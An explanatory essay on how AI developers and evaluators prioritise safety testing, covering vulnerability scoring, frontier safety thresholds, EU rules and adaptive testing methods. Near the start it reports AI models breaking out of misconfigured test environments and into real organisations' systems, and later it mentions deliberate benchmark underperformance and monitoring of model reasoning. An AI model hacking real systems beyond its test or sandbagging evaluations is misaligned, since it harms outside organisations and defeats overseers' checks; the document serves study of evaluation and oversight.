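In 2026, four AI developers discovered that they shared a fault in outside testing that none of them had examined closely. A company called Irregular was testing their models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet, although the prompt told the model that they weren't. Three Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

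The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the error until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It did so because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw.

In the first week of August, OpenAI and Meta disclosed break-ins that had happened during Irregular's tests. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Irregular described it as the same problem Anthropic had reported. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed this to the same issues and had told all the relevant developers about them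 in late July.

Four developers could each set sensible priorities and still leave out an inspection of the test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that an environment full of fictional targets may appear low-risk. Each developer would also have counted only its own benefit from inspecting the environment, although a check by any one of them could have protected all four. If someone had found the open connection in April, Google's incidents in May might not have happened. Responsibility was also unclear. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

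One ranking inside each company wouldn't have solved the problem, because there would still have been four rankings. Only Irregular dealt with all the customers, and outsiders had to wait for it or its customers to speak. On 7 August it declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. In its own account of the incidents, Irregular gave no total and argued that cases from a single test scenario were not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one.

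A company deciding what to repair should count the open connection once, since one repair fixes it everywhere. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. When the company estimates harm, it should count every organisation that a model broke into.

A developer can therefore make its inventory more useful by recording each deployment's outside evaluators, test environments and other suppliers, as well as its base model. Its contracts should also require suppliers to report a fault found at one customer to every other customer it might affect.

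### Central scores and local decisions in computer security

Security teams have to choose which software flaws to fix because there are far too many to fix at once. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main American database published 29,004 flaws in 2024. Organisations can rely on central scores or apply a shared decision procedure to their own circumstances.

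The most widely used score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3, if a flaw affects only the software that contains it, the score is the sum of exploitability and impact, up to a maximum of 10. Exploitability is higher if an attacker can work over a network and needs no password or help from the victim. Impact is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)],

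where *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, the corruption of data and the loss of service. CVSS counts a high loss as 0.56, so three high losses give an impact of 5.9. The easiest kind of attack adds 3.9, for a total of 9.8.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the forecasts daily, using evidence such as published attack code. EPSS doesn't estimate the damage or account for any particular organisation's defences. CVSS has optional adjustments for local conditions, but its basic score for a flaw is the same everywhere.

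*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that produces a recommended action instead of a number. In the version used by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, the recommendation depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how badly the attack would affect the organisation's work and the public. The recommendations range from "Track", which requires no immediate action, to "Act", which means fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

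Because of the last question, the result depends on where the software is used. On CISA's scale, a flaw in software that an emergency department can't work without counts as high impact, while the same flaw in software that only displays a canteen menu counts as low. Organisations can also use different trees. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* directs those whose work doesn't match its own tree to the others in version 2.0.

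Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system, the Exploitability Index, to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found very low agreement. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* that only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Four random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap was small but greater than chance would produce. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a severe flaw may not interest attackers, and a flaw they are likely to exploit may do little damage.

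Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers later used had received an EPSS forecast above 50% beforehand. Forecasts can do poorly on this measure and still be accurate. If EPSS gives 100 flaws a 10% chance each and attackers use ten of them, its forecasts are accurate even though none exceeded 50%. A company with time to fix only a few flaws could still benefit from knowing which ones had a 10% chance and which had a 0.1% chance. The more serious limitation is that over 22% of the flaws that attackers used had no EPSS score beforehand.

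A worldwide forecast can also mislead an organisation that faces unusual attackers. Hellsten and colleagues compared four scores on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that hackers attacked in 2015, and again found much disagreement. (Three of the paper's six authors work for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the scores.) EPSS gives very low probabilities to flaws in substation equipment because criminals would struggle to make money from them, so a low probability shouldn't reassure a grid operator that fears a hostile government. A hospital might have a similar reason to distrust a general forecast of how often people attack chatbots.

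Local decisions are comparable only if different people answer the questions in the same way, which is hard even with CVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) studied 196 professional users and found that they disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier ratings, largely because some definitions were ambiguous. SSVC also relies on judgement, and *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which considers such systems for attacks on language models, warns that organisations may interpret SSVC's questions differently. The pilot study described in CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* tested agreement, but the analysts were SSVC's own developers, who were probably more likely than other users to interpret the questions in the same way.

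*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, reports a more encouraging result. After practising on two examples, eight outside raters each answered 21 questions about a threat, and the researchers calculated its severity band from the answers. The bands matched those of the original rater in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%. Raw agreement can be high by chance if most threats fall in the same band, but the design is worth copying. A company can ask its teams for specific facts and use a shared rule to turn them into a decision.

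### A shared procedure for the portfolio

A similar tree could allocate testing in the four-deployment company. Each team answers up to two questions about its own deployment, and the answers determine how many blocks it gets.

| Deployment | Could a failure injure someone or destroy data? | Does a person check each output before it takes effect? | Can the public use it? | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
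| B: coding agent | Yes | No | Not asked | 3 |
| C: medical summariser | Yes | Yes | Not asked | 2 |
| A: public chat assistant | No | Not asked | Yes | 1 |
| D: internal search | No | Not asked | No | 0 |

This removes 102 units, but anyone who already knows the best allocation can write questions that produce it. The tree's real advantage is that it responds to facts headquarters might not hear about. If doctors stop reading the medical summaries before relying on them, C's team changes one answer and qualifies for a third block. A team can still give a false answer, but it is easier for an outsider to check whether doctors read the summaries than whether a test is worth 10 units or 30.

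The tree would work less well the following year. If nothing else had changed, B's next block would be worth only 7 units, but the tree would still assign B three more blocks. The company should therefore add a question about how much testing a deployment has had since its last major change.

A tree also does not keep requests within a budget. If the company launched two more agents like B, the six deployments would be entitled to twelve blocks, but the company has only six. SSVC has a related weakness in practice, since it was among the systems that put too many of the 600 Microsoft flaws into high-priority categories. The company could use the tree to find the deployments that need testing, then ask only their teams, and not D's, to estimate the value of each block and apply a cut-off.

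## Using thresholds and triggers instead of ranks

AI developers, public evaluators and regulators mostly decide what to test without publishing a ranking. They use thresholds, along with triggers, which are events that make a test due, such as a new version or a new tool. An organisation can apply a threshold to one system without working out how it compares with the others, which a ranking would require. For example, if a company requires a permissions review for any agent able to delete customer data, its staff can tell within minutes whether a new agent needs one, without scoring the company's other 199 deployments.

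### What makes a test due at the large developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets High and Critical levels, which require different safeguards. One threshold for self-improvement is fairly exact. A model crosses it if OpenAI can make a generation's worth of progress (such as the step from its o1 model to o3) in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

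Anyone who applies a threshold must decide how sure they need to be that a model has crossed it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Acting on such doubt is cautious but creates more work. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not will check none, while a company that acts whenever it can't rule out a crossing will check all five, although on average only one has crossed.

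The Astra case also shows that a model can need checks long before the public can use it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a tentative review of the 2025 version, a critic welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) during internal use. However, the critic objected that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment.

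OpenAI has since added or proposed triggers that don't depend on a release. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company now requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as safeguards for internal deployment. These triggers leave less room for argument because an event, such as a model gaining a tool, is much easier to observe than a level of capability.

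Other developers differ in how often they test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. Anthropic was the only one to schedule evaluations both by elapsed time and by changes in computing power. The South Korean company Naver tests every three months or when performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this point because they don't commit to a regular schedule. The comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

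Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company mostly sets a single level for each danger, while OpenAI and Anthropic use several. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind the best score, 50%, for monitoring outside changes that affect risk. Such changes are useful triggers because a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if attackers find an easier way to draw out its abilities.

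### How well developers prioritise their risks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Scores for how well a company prioritises its most severe and probable risks ranged from 0% to 75%. Cohere, which had the clearest process, scored highest. It starts with the risks that arise from its models' capabilities, then rates the likelihood and severity of each harm on a scale from low to very high. NVIDIA has a more elaborate formula (likelihood × severity × observability) but doesn't seem to apply it to specific scenarios. None of the twelve companies publishes probability and severity scores for detailed models of how a harm could happen, so outsiders can't check whether the worst scenarios get the most testing.

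Cohere gave the best explanation of how it orders its risks, but it had the lowest overall score and scored 0% for how rigorously it monitors its models' capabilities. It would therefore be a mistake to read too much into one criterion, since a clear order of priorities is of little use to a company that has not committed to the tests.

The scores measure what companies promise in public, and a company might do more or less than it promises. The assessors also have a stake in the method, because one of them, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the earlier framework that their criteria follow. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But the assessors published the quotations and reasons behind every score, so readers can check the scores themselves.

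Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on thresholds. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", so two teams could get the same results from testing the same model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

### How the UK institute chooses systems

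The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, acknowledged in February 2024 that it couldn't evaluate every released model. It chose which models to evaluate by estimating the risk that each had harmful capabilities, based on information such as training compute and how accessible the model was likely to be. It considered both open and restricted-access models.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a later account of its first year, gives a narrower rule. The institute had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general capability, and again used training compute as one way to identify them. The description doesn't mention accessibility. The institute admitted that this approach could miss other dangerous systems and planned to develop a better one.

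This threshold rises as the best models improve, which keeps the number of systems above it small enough for a limited staff. In effect, it ranks systems by capability and selects the top few. But it can exclude a system that would have qualified a year earlier. Suppose a model scores 70 on some measure when the previous best is 65, so the institute tests it. A year later the best score is 90, and another company releases a model that also scores 70 but that anyone can download and modify. The threshold excludes this second model because it is well short of the state of the art, even though its safeguards may be easier to remove than the first model's. The 2024 rule would have given the institute a reason to look at it.

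The institute also said it would ideally test a system again after a large update or new feature, such as web search, a longer memory for text or a service that lets customers retrain the model. An outside advance, such as a new way to get round safeguards, would ideally trigger a retest too.

It chose which dangers to test for by their potential for harm, whether government had special expertise, and whether others were already doing the work. The last two criteria bring it closer to choosing by marginal value.

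### The European compute line

European law sets thresholds for training computation, which a developer can check before it has a model to test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of general-purpose models must meet transparency and copyright duties if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above 10²⁵, the law treats a model as posing systemic risk, which roughly means that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across society. The provider must also ensure that such a model is safe and secure.

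A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

which is over the line. With 150 billion parameters the total is 9 × 10²⁴, which is under it. The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows its duties in advance. The price of this simplicity is that compute measures danger poorly. A smaller model with specialist training in biology could give more help to someone making a weapon than a larger general one.

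A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers use more compute. GPT-4, from 2023, is already above it. Still, the European Commission says the safety duties are relevant to only a small number of providers.

Those providers can meet their duties by following a code of practice. The rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement starts in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider runs light tests throughout a model's life. The provider chooses and justifies the trigger points for these tests, which can depend on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access or what tools the model can use. A worrying result leads to a broader or deeper assessment.

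The provider must carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market, however well the model does on the light tests. It must repeat the assessment if something undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, such as a serious incident or a material change in the model's abilities or use. It must also define measurable tiers for four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At least one tier for each risk must be higher than the model has reached.

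### Comparing a model with one that has already passed

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) lightens some of these duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". To use this rule, a provider first needs a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The provider must know enough about how the reference model works, which the code assumes if the provider built it. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

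The provider then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. It must not foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way from the reference. On good, lightweight benchmarks for that risk, the new model's scores must all be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference, such as a new tool or weaker safeguards, that could make the new model materially riskier. If it is unsure about the scores or the reference, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

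A model that meets these conditions gets four kinds of relief.

| Duty | What changes |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report to the AI Office every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish summaries of safety documents | Not required for the model's report, or for the provider's general policy if all its models qualify |

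The provider still has to assess the model itself before release, so the rule mainly saves time for outside evaluators, who are in especially short supply.

An invented set of scores shows how little the provider has to compare.

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 42 | 40 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 55 | 55 |
| Planning biology experiments | 31 | 38 |

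If the new model meets the other conditions, outsiders need to evaluate it for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk. Nobody has to decide how many points in biology are worth one in hacking, or where the new model ranks among the provider's other products. The provider applies the logic of a partial order to two models and one risk at a time. If it launches 50 variants, comparing each with the reference model takes 50 comparisons per risk. A complete ranking of all 51 models would settle the order of 1,275 pairs, most of which don't affect what anyone tests.

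The rule has weaknesses. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having had the full assessment. Small gains can also add up across releases. Suppose a provider accepts one extra point on a benchmark as immaterial, then uses the new model as the reference for the next one. After ten releases the score could be ten points higher, although no single comparison showed a material change. The code doesn't clearly prevent this, because it has no rule on whether a model that relied on the exemption can later serve as a reference. A provider can avoid the problem by always comparing new models with the original reference model.

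Models that rely on the same reference can also lose their exemptions together. If the reference turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If one outside team had to evaluate seven models one after another, at 20 days each, the work would take 140 business days, but six months has only about 125.

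### Starting with a light test

Mougan and colleagues explain that European Union measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced, so regulators can't demand the most thorough test by default. A test is suitable if it gives the regulator useful information about the risk, so it must be realistic, specific to that risk, sensitive to changes in ability and scientifically sound. It is necessary if no lighter test would give as much information. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit, given the model's risk and the provider's size. A month-long study might be suitable and necessary but still too burdensome for a small company whose model shows no sign of danger.

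They suggest starting with lighter tests and working up to heavier ones. In their cyber example, a regulator would normally require HonestCyberEval, the lightest of the three tests. If a model clearly fails it, that is already reassuring. If there were signs of higher risk, the regulator could require BountyBench or even CyberGym. Evaluators would keep testing until they were confident enough in their estimate of the risk, an approach the EU's precautionary principle also supports.

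The example is deliberately simplified, and Mougan and colleagues don't report results from using it. One of them, Dan Lahav, owns shares in Irregular, the testing company behind the misconfigured exercises.

The UK institute had already described a similar scheme, which it called a work in progress.

| Tier | Reason for testing | Methods | Time for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Quick search for concerns | Automated tests | A few days |
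| Standard | Light tests suggest a relevant gain over earlier models | Manual work, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | A large jump in ability, or worrying results from standard tests | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies of how much a model helps people | Several weeks |

Monitoring can work in stages too. In OpenAI's new system, classifiers (automatic filters) flag suspicious activity by a model, and automated investigators then examine its reasoning and tool use. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so even a staged system can use a lot of compute when it has to monitor everything.

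The saving depends on how well the light test separates dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose an evaluator has 40 systems, five of which are dangerous. A light test takes three days and flags 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. A deep test takes 30 days and is always right. Light tests on all 40 take 120 days and flag four dangerous systems and seven safe ones. Deep tests on those eleven take another 330 days.

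| Plan | Days of testing | Dangerous systems found |
|---|---|---|
| Deep tests on all 40 | 1,200 | 5 |
| Light tests, then deep tests on those flagged | 450 | 4 |
| Deep tests on 15 chosen at random | 450 | 1.9 on average |

With 450 days available, the staged plan finds about twice as many dangerous systems as random choice. But it clears one dangerous system without a deep test, and running more deep tests on the flagged systems won't find it. The institute says it is an open question how reliably a light test predicts the result of a deeper one. An evaluator can make the light test more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. If it flagged every dangerous system and 40% of the safe ones, the evaluator would run 19 deep tests and the plan would take 690 days.

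### When several systems cross at once

A threshold determines which systems need a check but not which to check first. If three systems cross it in the same week and only one team can test them, someone still has to rank them.

Suppose all three are already in use inside a company, and each causes some expected harm every week until the team finishes testing and fixing it.

| System | Expected harm per week | Weeks to test and fix | Harm per week ÷ weeks needed |
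|---|---|---|---|
| P: research agent | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Q: coding assistant | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| R: support agent | 6 | 2 | 3 |

If the team starts with the most harmful system, the order is P, R, Q. P causes harm for four weeks, R for six and Q for seven, so the total is 32 + 36 + 35 = 103 units. If the team goes by the last column, the order is Q, R, P and the total is 5 + 18 + 56 = 79. Of the six possible orders, this one has the lowest total and the first has the highest. Doing Q before P delays the work on P by one week, which adds 8 units, but fixes Q four weeks sooner, which saves 20.

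This calculation would change if the company could switch the systems off while they wait for testing. P causes the most harm per week, so the company should suspend it first if it can, whatever its place in the queue. OpenAI did something similar when it paused work on Astra. When a rule forbids use before testing, a shortage of testers delays deployment but causes no extra harm. But the developer loses money every week it waits, which gives it a strong reason to press for a shorter test.

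Queues also grow as thresholds age. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is revising thresholds that largely date from 2023, now that its models are approaching or crossing them. Once every new model is above the highest threshold, that threshold no longer distinguishes between them. The company then needs either a higher threshold or a way to rank the models above the existing one.

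### Systems just below the line

A threshold can miss many small risks that together exceed the large ones it catches. In the four-deployment portfolio, a threshold of 50 units of expected harm covers the chat assistant, the coding agent and the medical summariser, which total 230 units. Suppose the company adds 60 small internal agents with 8 units each. None of them would be checked because each falls below the threshold, but together they total 480 units, more than twice as much as the three deployments it covers.

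The company could lower the threshold to 8, but it would then have 63 deployments to test. It would be better to apply the threshold to groups as well. If all 60 agents run on the same model with similar permissions, their combined 480 units would trigger one thorough test of what they share. That test would miss faults found in only one agent, but each of those faults can do only limited damage.

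Developers can also keep a model just below a threshold. A model with 170 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations to train and falls under Europe's safety duties, while one with 165 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ and does not. The smaller model would be almost as capable and dangerous. A company could similarly train a model to do badly on the light benchmarks that decide whether it is "similarly safe". Samwald and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring tests that bring out a model's full abilities and guard against deliberate underperformance.

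A company that writes its own thresholds can change them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI published no explanation for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether those results were the reason.

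The Anthropic and OpenAI policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed also allowed each company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under its policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little extra risk. That can be true of each company alone, but if several reason this way, they can all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen at first.

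An evaluator can make its threshold harder to exploit by keeping some details secret, as the UK institute does with its methods. But developers can't prepare for a test they don't know about, and the public can't check whether the institute applied the same standard to everyone. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conditions that trigger a test and keep the test questions private.

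## Moving test runs as results arrive

An evaluator who gives a deep test only to systems flagged by a light test is already using early results to decide where later effort goes. Automated tests may take only minutes, so the evaluator can repeat that decision after every run. This is sequential allocation, in which the evaluator updates an estimate after each run and uses it to choose the next.

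Moving test runs as results arrive would help the company with four deployments, which has so far decided where all six blocks will go before running any of them. In its table, a second block on the coding agent (B) is worth 20 units. If the first block finds nothing after hundreds of attempts, that figure is probably too high, and the next block may do more good on the medical summariser (C).

### Thompson sampling step by step

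Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when its inventor wanted to divide patients between two treatments while learning which was better. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains a version for results with two possible values, such as pass and fail.

The tester keeps two counts for each scenario, α and β. Both start at 1 if the tester knows nothing about the failure rate. Each failure adds 1 to α, each clean run adds 1 to β, and the estimated failure rate is

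α ÷ (α + β).

After ten runs with two failures, the counts are 3 and 9 and the estimate is 25%. If the eleventh run fails, α rises to 4 and the estimate rises to 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. The counts also define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure rate is and that narrows as runs accumulate.

To choose the next run, the tester draws one plausible failure rate at random from each scenario's curve and runs the scenario with the highest draw. If some failures matter more than others, the tester can multiply each draw by an impact score and run the scenario with the highest product. Here is an invented example of one round.

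| Scenario | Failures so far | Estimated rate | Rate drawn | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | 2 of 10 | 25% | 22% | 5 | 1.10 |
| Look up a booking | 5 of 10 | 50% | 55% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Change a flight | Not yet run | 50% | 70% | 3 | 2.10 |

The tester runs the flight change. If it passes, its counts become 1 and 2, its estimate falls to 33%, and the tester draws again for all three scenarios.

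The random draw keeps the tester from giving up on a scenario too early. In one of Russo and colleagues' examples, two options have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five tries with two successes. For a tester looking for faults, a "success" is a failure of the system. A rule that always picks the highest estimate would choose the first option almost forever. Thompson sampling chooses the three options with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%, which are the chances that each has the highest success rate. It almost never tries the second option, which is almost certainly worse than the first, but keeps trying the third.

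The starting counts matter when failures are rare. With counts of 1 and 1, a failure on the first run raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. If similar scenarios have usually failed about 1% of the time, the tester could start with 1 and 100 instead, and the same failure would raise the estimate only from 1% to 2%. Russo and colleagues found in simulations that starting counts based on relevant experience made learning faster.

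### A trial on 70 airline-service scenarios

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Chowdhury tested this approach on an AI agent that handled airline bookings, cancellations, flight changes and payments for a simulated customer. Both the agent and the customer ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Fifty of the 70 scenarios came from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and the researchers added the other 20.

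They gave each scenario a fixed impact score before looking at any results. A scenario scored 5 if it called for an irreversible action, 4 if it changed a record and involved payment or confirmation, 3 if it changed a record without either, and 1 if it only looked something up. A run failed if the agent's actions and the final state of the records didn't match a reference answer.

The researchers had 824 recorded runs, between 6 and 17 per scenario. They shuffled the runs and supplied them to each method as if it were choosing live tests, then repeated this with 30 different shuffles. Each time a method found a failure in a scenario, it earned that scenario's impact score. An "oracle" with access to every result in advance set the maximum score for each budget.

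The simplest adaptive method that used impact scored each scenario by multiplying its impact by the failure rate observed so far. It ran the highest-scoring scenario 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It treated untried scenarios as certain to fail, so it tried the high-impact ones early. The most elaborate method, contextual Thompson sampling, also used 17 features of each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment. After every run, it refitted a statistical model that predicted failure from those features, then counted the prediction for each scenario as two extra runs of that scenario. It could therefore make an informed estimate of a scenario's failure rate before running it.

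The table shows the share of the oracle's score that each method achieved.

| Method | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Failure rate only | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Impact × failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling, no features | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

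With 50 runs, the contextual method found 86.1% of what the oracle could find, and uniform testing found 24.9%. The simple rule reached 82.1%, so most of the gain over uniform testing came simply from using impact scores and early results. At 100 runs the simple rule was slightly ahead of the contextual method, 81.3% to 79.7%, though the difference was not statistically significant, and at 300 runs it was clearly behind.

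Maji and Chowdhury attribute the gap at 300 runs to the simple rule choosing at random 10% of the time, no matter how many results it has. Another likely reason is that the rule can drop a scenario after a single pass. If a scenario that fails half the time passes its first run, the rule gives it a score of zero and returns to it only by chance, while Thompson sampling would still estimate its failure rate at 33%.

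Uniform testing did badly partly because 24 of the scenarios never failed in a recorded run. Uniform testing used 34.2% of its first 50 runs on these scenarios, compared with 2.8% for the contextual method. The contextual method also found about five times as much impact per dollar, but the researchers counted only the cost of the simulated customer, not the agent's.

### What the airline trial leaves open

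The study covers one kind of work and an old model that failed often. Its published costs imply that about 22 of the 50 uniform runs ended in failure, so an adaptive method had plenty of failures to learn from. If an agent failed in 1% of runs, 50 uniform runs would produce no failures about 60% of the time. Impact scores would still be useful, but observed failure rates would be almost no help in choosing where to test next. It is therefore unclear how large the advantage would be for a current agent, and the study is weak evidence about rare, severe failures.

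The 30 shuffles replay the same 824 results, so the significance tests show that the findings don't depend on the order of those results, but not that they would hold for another agent. Replay also has a limited number of results for each scenario, so every method eventually has to switch to another one. A live tester could keep running the same failing scenario indefinitely.

That matters because the scoring gives full credit for finding the same fault again. The oracle's score at 50 runs was 250, from fifty failures with an impact of 5 each. Since some scenarios had up to 17 recorded runs, those fifty failures could in principle have come from three scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that finding more failures need not mean finding more kinds of failure. A company that wants to repair its agent should stop running a scenario once it understands the fault, and resume when engineers think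 they have fixed it.

For most companies, multiplying impact by failure rate is a sensible start because they can do it in a spreadsheet. Plain Thompson sampling is worth the extra work when there are several hundred runs to divide. The scenario features seem to help mainly when there are very few runs.

### Finding failures or estimating a failure rate

A method that looks for failures gives a biased estimate of how often a system fails. In the airline trial, about 44 of the contextual method's 50 runs ended in failure, twice as many as with uniform testing, because the method concentrated runs where failures were common. Treating this as the agent's failure rate would give 87% instead of about 43%. Maji and Chowdhury recommend separate budgets for finding failures and for estimating reliability.

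To estimate an overall failure rate, a tester should use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician who published it in 1934. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply it to model evaluation. If a group of requests has size *N* and its results have standard deviation *S*, its share of the runs should be proportional to

*N* × *S*.

For results that are either pass or fail, *S* is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the failure rate. Suppose a chat assistant fails 10% of the time, a coding agent fails 1% of the time, and both handle the same traffic. Their standard deviations are 0.30 and about 0.10, so out of 400 runs, about 300 should go to the assistant and 100 to the agent. The estimate of the overall failure rate then has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. An equal split would need about 500 runs to reach the same standard error. If the agent handled nine times as much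 traffic as the assistant, about 100 runs should go to the assistant and 300 to the agent.

Other goals lead to quite different splits of the same 400 runs. In the table, traffic is again equal, and an agent failure is assumed to do 20 times as much harm as an assistant failure.

| Goal | Assistant (fails 10%) | Agent (fails 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find as many failures as possible | 400 | 0 |
| Find failures that do the most harm in total | 0 | 400 |
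| Estimate the overall failure rate | 300 | 100 |
| Estimate the average harm per request | 52 | 348 |

In the first two rows, repeated failures count in full, as they did in the airline trial. A company therefore has to decide what its test runs are for before it chooses a method, because the rule "test the riskiest system first" doesn't specify their purpose.

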